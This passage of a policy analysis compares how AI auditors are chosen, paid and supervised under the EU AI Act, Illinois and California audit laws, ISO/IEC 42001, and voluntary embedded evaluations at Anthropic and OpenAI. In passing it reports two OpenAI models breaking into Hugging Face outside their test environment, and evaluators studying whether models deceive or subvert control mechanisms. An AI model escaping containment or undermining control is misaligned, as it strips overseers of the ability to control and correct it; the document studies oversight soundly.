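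The developer still chooses and pays the assessment body, which puts the arrangement at about grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Biometric systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities are an exception. If such a system needs outside assessment, a public supervisor does it, so the developer cannot pick a lenient assessor.

The Act puts some direct pressure on assessors. National authorities can demand their files and withdraw their designation, and the Commission can step in if a country fails to act. Notified bodies also face fines, with the same ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a group with TÜV Rheinland's revenue of €2.3 billion, 3% is €69 million, more than the roughly €40 million implied by the 2021 French judgment over breast implants. The Digital Services Act has no such fines for auditors.

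The Act gives notified bodies fairly good access on paper. They can examine the data used to train and test a system, and can run their own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory. They can inspect the trained model itself only after other reasonable methods have failed.

Notified bodies must also tell one another about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. This makes a failed application harder to hide than if developers had to report it themselves, although a developer that expects a refusal might withdraw its application first.

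The AI Act's supervision of notified bodies looks weaker than that of the reformed medical device system, where experts from other countries join inspections. Under the Act, the Commission investigates a body when there is reason to doubt it. The PIP scandal makes it hard to be confident that such reasons will be noticed in time. The Act also does not require notified bodies to publish their reports, so outsiders will mostly have to trust the supervisors.

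Certificates last up to four years for stand-alone systems and five years for AI in products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented at the start do not. Whether a system that keeps learning needs a new assessment will depend largely on how broadly the developer describes those planned changes.

Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), a working paper by a professor of financial regulation, reports that member states were still designating notified bodies in May 2026. It names a public laboratory as a likely candidate in France and the private TÜV firms in Germany. To avoid a shortage of certifiers, the amended Act lets those that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI inside them, if they have shown that they are independent and competent. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January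 28, 2028. This should reduce queues like the one that formed under the new medical device rules, though experience with medical devices may not help certifiers much in assessing neural networks.

### One law, many authorities

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but many governments have been slow to set them up. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

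That count is a crude measure, because a country with a capable regulator might be late with its paperwork. But delays also affected large countries such as Germany, whose implementing law cleared its upper house only in July 2026. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision in the federal network regulator and called for the authorities to build capacity quickly. The association's members stand to gain from certification work, but its concern about capacity is reasonable.

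The Act sets maximum fines, but a developer's actual risk depends on national law and practice. Suppose one country examines 10% of systems a year and fines violators €2 million on average, and another examines 1% and fines them €200,000. The expected penalty for a violation is €200,000 a year in the first country and €2,000 in the second, a hundredfold difference under the same €15 million ceiling. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, and those reports would be better evidence of enforcement than the text of the Act.

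The 2026 amendments reduce this variation somewhat. If the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise the system. The Commission also gains powers over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. So the Commission will usually supervise a frontier developer's own chatbot, while a national authority will supervise a hiring tool that another company builds on the same model.

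Central enforcement helps only if it has enough staff. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item, reports that the EU-level enforcement team had 36 officials when the new powers began and that eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030. The PCAOB sent a team almost as large as the EU's to Hong Kong to review eight audits. The amending law says the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff, but only in its preamble and subject to the budget.

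### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

No notified body assesses general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable of these, which it calls models with systemic risk, but developers can do the testing themselves. The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act.

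Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

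Both exceptions have good reasons. Repeating a full outside evaluation for every small update would waste scarce experts' time, and a developer cannot hire suitable evaluators if there are none. But the developer is the first to decide whether each exception applies, and it also sets the terms for evaluators. If it offers little access, little money and a tight deadline, it may get no suitable applicants.

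The Code limits this problem by requiring the developer to justify any missing outside evaluation in its report to the AI Office, and to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The public may see only a summary of that report. Requiring a justification is much better than allowing developers to skip outside evaluation without explanation, but it depends on officials being willing to reject weak justifications.

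The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can propose another way to comply, which might not involve an outside evaluator.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to reduce risks. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

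The AI Office can appoint independent experts for its own evaluations and request access to a model, including its source code. This may prove to be the Act's best form of outside assessment for frontier AI, because the developer neither chooses the assessor nor controls the scope. However, the AI Office may evaluate a model only when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Act sets no fixed timetable like the PCAOB's, so how often evaluations happen will depend on staff and political will.

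The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered both safety and copyright (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

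The more serious test concerns incidents at two leading developers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while acting outside their test environment. 高 also reported a complaint from a leading member of the European Parliament that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the regulatory response in October. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

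*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models. That was an exaggeration, since the high-risk rules were more than a year away. The Commission was also still drafting some of its procedures in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposal under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

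So far, the Commission has reportedly used its new powers only to ask questions. Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement, especially since the Commission took two years to fine X. But a developer deciding today how much access to give an outside evaluator has not yet seen anyone penalized for giving too little.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Many companies will want a certificate even where the Act doesn't require one, and they can already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, including who is responsible for oversight, how staff assess a system's effects, and what policies they follow on bias and data quality. An accredited certifier can audit the organization and certify that its management system meets the standard.

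The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe or fair. ISO 14001 certificates for environmental management have the same limit. The organization also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so readers should check its scope before relying on it.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, requires the certifiers to use audit teams competent in AI and its risks and to allow enough time for the audit. It adds to the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars them from advising a client on the system they certify. However, the client still selects and pays the certifier. Accreditation alone also offers limited reassurance, because the Karachi factory's certificate came from a system in which a separate body oversaw the certifiers.

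The certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, which Langenbucher describes as modeled on ISO/IEC 42001. Once the EU recognizes it, developers who follow it would be presumed to meet the Act's quality management rules. They would still have to show that their systems meet the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

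### Do AI assessors have enough to lose?

In the theory of financial markets, a gatekeeper is a private party, such as an auditor, that can stop a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Its reputation with other clients should keep it honest, as in DeAngelo's theory of auditing. *AI Gatekeepers* examines whether this works for three kinds of AI assessor: established auditors and law firms, new specialist firms, and publicly accredited bodies such as notified bodies.

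Langenbucher argues that the new specialists have little reputation to lose, so they have a reason to issue overly favorable certificates. The New York auditor that "passed" tools despite large gaps in its data gives this some support. But a new firm also has a reputation to build, and one that does only AI audits could lose its whole business in a scandal. TÜV Rheinland was well known and still missed PIP's fraud. In the first audits of online platforms, the only auditor to fail a platform on systemic risk was FTI, which is not one of the Big Four.

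The argument is therefore strongest for a small firm that depends on a few clients and doubts that anyone will check its work. Public accreditation is a good remedy there, because even a new firm then has a license to lose. Langenbucher also favors accreditation.

The next claim is that AI assessors apply vague rules. Researchers have not settled what "fairness" or "explainability" means, and AI laws leave much of the detail to standards that are still changing, whereas accounting rules are far more established. The European platform audits support this claim for systemic risk, but not for plainer duties such as providing an API for advertising data. The AI Act also contains duties that an assessor can check without defining fairness, such as ensuring that a system keeps logs. Vague rules are therefore a reason to be careful about liability for only some of an assessor's conclusions.

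Langenbucher concludes that lawmakers should not impose strict liability on AI assessors, based on these two claims and the gap between what the public expects a certificate to cover and what assessors check. Under strict liability, an assessor pays for the harm covered by the rule even if it was careful. Supporters of strict liability for financial gatekeepers say that it spares courts from deciding what reasonable care would have been, which might seem especially useful when the rules are vague. But a court would still have to decide whether the certificate was wrong, which is easy when an implant ruptures but hard when the question is whether a credit model was fair.

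Making assessors liable for damage would also raise their fees, even for careful developers. Suppose an assessor certifies 100 systems, each of which would cause €10 million of damage if it failed. Ninety come from careful developers and have a 1% chance of failing, while ten come from reckless ones and have an 11% chance. An assessor who cannot tell them apart expects to pay €200,000 per system and must add that to every fee. The careful developers then pay twice the expected cost of their own failures, while the reckless ones pay less than a fifth of theirs. Some careful developers may leave the market, and a small assessor might go bankrupt after a single failure.

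To address part of this, supporters of strict liability suggest capping damages, which would make the risk easier to insure. Insurers could then charge careless assessors more. Assessors would also have a strong reason to get better at telling careful developers from reckless ones. This seems more promising for physical injuries than for discrimination, where both the harm and its cause are harder to establish.

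The contrast with financial auditors is also smaller than it appears. Langenbucher explains that neither Germany nor the United States made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the Wirecard and Enron frauds. The argument against strict liability is not a reason to exempt AI assessors from ordinary liability for negligence. The French courts held TÜV Rheinland at fault for ignoring an obvious anomaly in PIP's purchases, and a court could apply the same reasoning to an AI assessor that ignored a failed test.

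Instead of strict liability, Langenbucher proposes independence rules like those for notified bodies, and a committee at the client, similar to a board's audit committee, to work with the assessor. Assessors would also jointly publish their general methods and standards, but give each client only a compact certificate or score. This would protect trade secrets and let outsiders criticize the methods. But in the audit of X, a compact certificate would have included FTI's mistaken conclusion about the advertising database but not the failed test that contradicted it.

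## Audit laws in Illinois and California

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which the EU's AI Act does not require. But Illinois has not assigned anyone to check the auditors. In September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. The main duties in all three laws have yet to begin, so the evidence consists of their texts and the arguments over them.

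### Which developers Illinois covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a company that meets both of these tests:

- It has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
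- It and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

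The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the law, which requires it to follow its framework, publish reports on new models, and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit does not seem to cover it.

The law lists ten topics that the framework must address but leaves the developer to decide what to promise. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons during testing, while another promises only to consider such results before release. Both could pass the audit, but the second could do so more easily. Online platforms in the EU also write many of the benchmarks for their own audits. The problem is somewhat less serious in Illinois because anyone can read the framework,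 and the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Still, a clean report would mainly be evidence that a company kept its promises, and only indirect evidence that its models are safe.

### Who can do the audit, and what they can see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. No public body tests or licenses the auditors, so in practice the developer decides whether its auditor is competent, though the attorney general may disagree.

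Under the independence rule, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the payment, or its amount, depend on the result. The law does not define a financial interest. It would surely include shares, but it is less clear whether it would include a large consulting contract. The law also does not limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client or prohibit the auditor's staff from taking jobs there. Illinois relies partly on disclosure instead, since the report must describe any conflicts of interest the auditor's staff have and how the auditor manages conflicts. The developer chooses the auditor rather than having one assigned at random, as in Gujarat, so the arrangement is at about grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

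The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This gives it a considerable advantage over New York's bias auditors. But the law does not mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, and developers may argue that "materials" means only documents.

Developers can also make auditors read documents on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are reasonable, since a leaked description of a model's dangerous capabilities could be dangerous. But an auditor without notes will find it hard to show later what the audit involved, and nobody else will be able to check it. PCAOB inspectors depend on audit firms' working papers to check their audits.

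### What the state and the public can read

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. Finally, it must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report. The section on methods could be especially useful, because in the first audit of X the details were more reliable than some of the conclusions.

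Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to meet other legal duties. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

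Even if it asks, the state is entitled only to the redacted version. A developer could black out a serious weakness in how it protects its models, and the officials who enforce the law would see only that something was missing. The law exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, which suggests legislators expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps through lawsuits, but officials would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

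### What a developer or an auditor could lose

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A large developer can be penalized if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives nobody else a right to sue, though it leaves other laws in place.

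A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum penalty for online platforms, 6% of annual revenue, would be $30 million for the smaller company and $3 billion for the larger.

If an audit cost $2 million, a developer that skipped its first one and paid the $1 million fine would save $1 million. Most developers would probably buy the audit anyway, because refusing would badly hurt their reputation with customers and risk a $3 million fine the next time. The low maximum matters more when complying is expensive. If a developer's framework required more testing before a launch, and the delay would cost $20 million in sales, the fine alone would not justify waiting.

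None of these penalties applies to the auditor. The act has no fine for a careless or dishonest audit, and it creates no license that an auditor could lose. The attorney general could argue that an audit by an incompetent or conflicted firm is not the audit the law requires, and seek a penalty from the developer, which gives developers some reason to avoid the worst auditors. An auditor might also be sued under ordinary fraud or negligence law, but the act doesn't make such a suit easier. The auditor's main risk is to its reputation, as in the EU's platform audits.

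### California's registry

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Both give their duties to California's Government Operations Agency.

AB 1405, as enacted, requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can help make a weapon might fall outside this definition, in which case the tester would not need to register.

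To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and describes its services, certifications, procedures and standards. The law sets no entrance exam or minimum experience, so being on the registry will say little about an auditor's skill. The rules of conduct are more useful:

- An auditor may not evaluate controls or systems that it helped to design or run.
- It may not have a relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although normal pay for the audit is acceptable.
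- Anyone who had a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months may not work on the audit.
- The report must disclose material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had.
- The auditor must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years.

The last rule could be awkward for an auditor whose client restricts note-taking.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law prohibits seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to apply as soon as it ends has a reason to be lenient.

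Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids duplication, but accountants and specialist AI auditors could face different discipline for the same mistake.

### Designation and discipline

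SB 813 adds an optional higher status for AI auditors, the independent verification organization (IVO). The agency gives this designation to auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing suitable methods. It must publish its requirements and criteria by January 1, 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show their qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use.

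An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Like the Illinois rule, this prohibits the crudest form of bribery. It does not remove the more common conflict of interest, which is that an auditor wants the client to hire it again the next year.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to take account of:

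- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations, for instance in an application or audit report;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the organization's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Any violation of AB 1405 by an auditor on the registry is grounds for removal and for referral to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. The auditor first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

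Enforcement under AB 1405 is much stronger than in Illinois, but much weaker than the PCAOB's. The bill lets the agency investigate reports of misconduct, but does not provide for routine inspections and sets no fines of its own. New York City's enforcement also relied on complaints, and the city received two in two years. A client has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor, and outsiders may never see the audit report, because California does not require the auditor to give it to anyone but the client. The most likely whistleblowers are the auditor's employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

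Each IVO must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. It does not have to report how many of the systems it assessed did badly. That figure would help identify an auditor that never fails anyone, such as the one researchers found in New York.

### How a legal shield became ordinary evidence

SB 813 was a very different bill in March 2025, when it would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers of AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete legal defense except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts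 the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable.

The committee also warned of a race to the bottom, because certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. In a hypothetical case, if a developer faces a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, a certificate that provides a complete defense is worth $10 million a year to it, even if the certifier barely looked at the system. The developer would therefore gladly pay for a certificate that was easy to get. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought that only a handful of organizations would qualify.

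In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. An injured person could overcome this presumption with contrary evidence. The bill stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to change the type of legal protection before trying again. The presumption had been dropped by June 2026, and an Assembly committee then added the clause that became law. It makes an audit that followed a standard identified under the act "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

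This may change little, since a lawyers' group that opposed the original bill pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable safety practices. But the difference in incentives is large. If an audit now cuts the developer's chance of losing the lawsuit from 2% to 1.8%, it is worth $1 million a year instead of $10 million. The injured person's lawyers can also ask who did the audit and how, so a careful audit should help the developer more than a lax one. However, fewer developers will volunteer for an audit that protects them so little.

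### A mandate in one state, a regulator in the other

| | Illinois | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year, if it is large enough | No |
| Does the auditor need state approval? | No | Must register for audits tied to state law, from 2029; can also seek designation as an IVO |
| Who usually pays the auditor? | The developer | The company being assessed |
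| Is there a duty to publish the report? | Yes, a summary and a redacted copy | No |
| What can the state do to a bad auditor? | Nothing under the act | Suspend or remove it, and refer it to the attorney general |

Auditors in Illinois will have a steady income but face no official sanction for hiding a client's failure, while California has a sanction but doesn't ensure a steady income. These gaps weaken both laws. Suppose an auditor would lose $3 million in future profit by reporting a failure, and $10 million in other business if a cover-up came to light. Hiding the failure is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 30%. If exposure also cost the auditor a registration worth $5 million, the break-even point would fall to 20%. But the registration is worth that much only if enough companies buy audits that require it, and neither law requires companies to buy those audits.

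Developers could connect the two systems through their choice of auditor. A company covered by the Illinois law might hire a California IVO to help show that its auditor has "demonstrated competence". If this became common, an auditor that lost its California designation would also lose its clients in Illinois, which would make the threat of suspension much more serious.

### Whether there is a profession to regulate

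The main objection to requiring AI audits now is that there are hardly any AI auditors. In a letter on AB 1405, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits.

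These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but a nonprofit that supports digital rights also sees a problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are very hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the key risks.

The objection is strong against any law that asks an auditor to certify a model as safe. It is weaker against the Illinois law, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or who has access to its models, without settling any scientific dispute. However, the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, and frontier AI has no equivalent standards. Auditors will probably adapt general standards, as they did for online platforms, and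 may again differ in how much evidence they require.

Supporters of California's laws treat the lack of standards as a reason to act. The Alliance for Secure AI told the Assembly committee that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that this gap would become harder to defend as systems grew more capable. When Newsom signed SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that California had to lead because Washington was unable or unwilling to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

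SB 813 may not produce common standards, though. The July 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write them. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise for every use of AI, from health care to transportation. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will draw on existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. This approach is more realistic, but two IVOs could use different benchmarks and reach different conclusions about the same model.

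Waiting for an auditing profession to appear before requiring audits also has a drawback, because few people will train as AI auditors if nobody has to hire them. But a sudden mandate can create long queues, as the EU found with medical devices. Illinois's audit duty starts about 18 months after the law's signing, which seems a reasonable compromise, especially since few companies are likely to meet both thresholds.

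Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, defended it at the signing by saying that government had responded to the risks of cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards, not by banning them or doing nothing, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which makes them less likely to resist the audits but may also mean that they do not expect the audits to be very demanding. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal went further in some ways. It would let evaluators publish most of their concerns, including those about the developer's conduct during the review. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not have to depend on the companies they examine.

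### Other states and Congress

California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Unlike the Illinois law, neither requires an outside audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An early version of SB 53 required a yearly audit, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement. In July 2026, California legislators were considering two bills that would require yearly audits of companion chatbots, which would give the state's registry much more work.

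Virginia has started by studying whether to license IVOs, under HB 797 and its Senate counterpart, SB 384. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists both bills as enacted.

TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 813, worries that developers will face conflicting rules in different states. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have much in common, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard.

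Federal law could still replace these state laws. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In August 2026, Congress was still considering a range of AI bills (Steptoe, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would combine the Illinois mandate with stronger oversight than California's. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it access to staff and unredacted documents. A federal center would license the IVOs, review their results, and suspend or otherwise discipline those that broke the rules. On paper, this is a better design than either state's, but it is only a discussion draft.

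Illinois will let developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own, but only if the state has designated the federal standard as substantially equivalent, which means it must also require independent audits. This condition protects the audit requirement only while the state law remains in force. If Congress overrides state AI laws before 2028 without requiring audits itself, the first audits under the Illinois law may never take place.

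## Voluntary audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028, but by the end of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The first results suggest that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings without a legal mandate. However, the developers still decide what the evaluators see and how much of the evidence the public can read.

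### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It depends on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees. However, it accepts a lot of free access to the companies' models.

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive this access.

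METR's six-member team at Anthropic can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic provides equipment and workspace and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

These terms are better than the previous ones, which let Anthropic veto an entire review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was produced for METR under that older agreement. The reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but if Anthropic had blocked the review, readers could not have known about it.

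METR investigated much more deeply for its next review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

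METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second finding is decent evidence of independence, since a captured evaluator would probably have left it out.

The evidence is harder to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about the pace of progress. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended on the missing material. From this, readers can see where they are relying on METR's judgment, but it doesn't help them check that judgment.

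*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

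The social ties are a problem, but METR contradicted Anthropic on the threshold, which is evidence that the ties don't decide its conclusions. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because bank supervisors have state authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The Accenture arrangement is therefore at about grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of auditor independence. METR fits the scale less neatly, because Anthropic gives it access but does not pay it.

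### OpenAI's narrower pilots

A year earlier, OpenAI had kept much tighter control over its outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from their contracts, which required them to get written approval before publishing. The contract terms were also confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and payment never depended on the result.

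On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising embedded evaluators the same level of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

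Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in the most detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks, starting in early December 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |
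| Support from the developer | Free model use, equipment and workspace, but no payment | Computing, devices and workspace, but no payment |
| Limits on publication | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The published terms do not cover who can end the pilot early.

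The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. If that is right, Transluce could find a similar problem in an unreleased model and have no right to tell the public. The board committee would know, but it is part of the organization being assessed.

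Apollo Research, which looks for AI models that secretly pursue their own aims, wanted access equivalent to an employee's but accepted less. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. They will study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. Apollo has warned that the limits might prevent it from reaching a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

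NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for letting them in voluntarily, but thought it had fallen short of the pledge. The pilot may be a first step, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, though the details are not settled.

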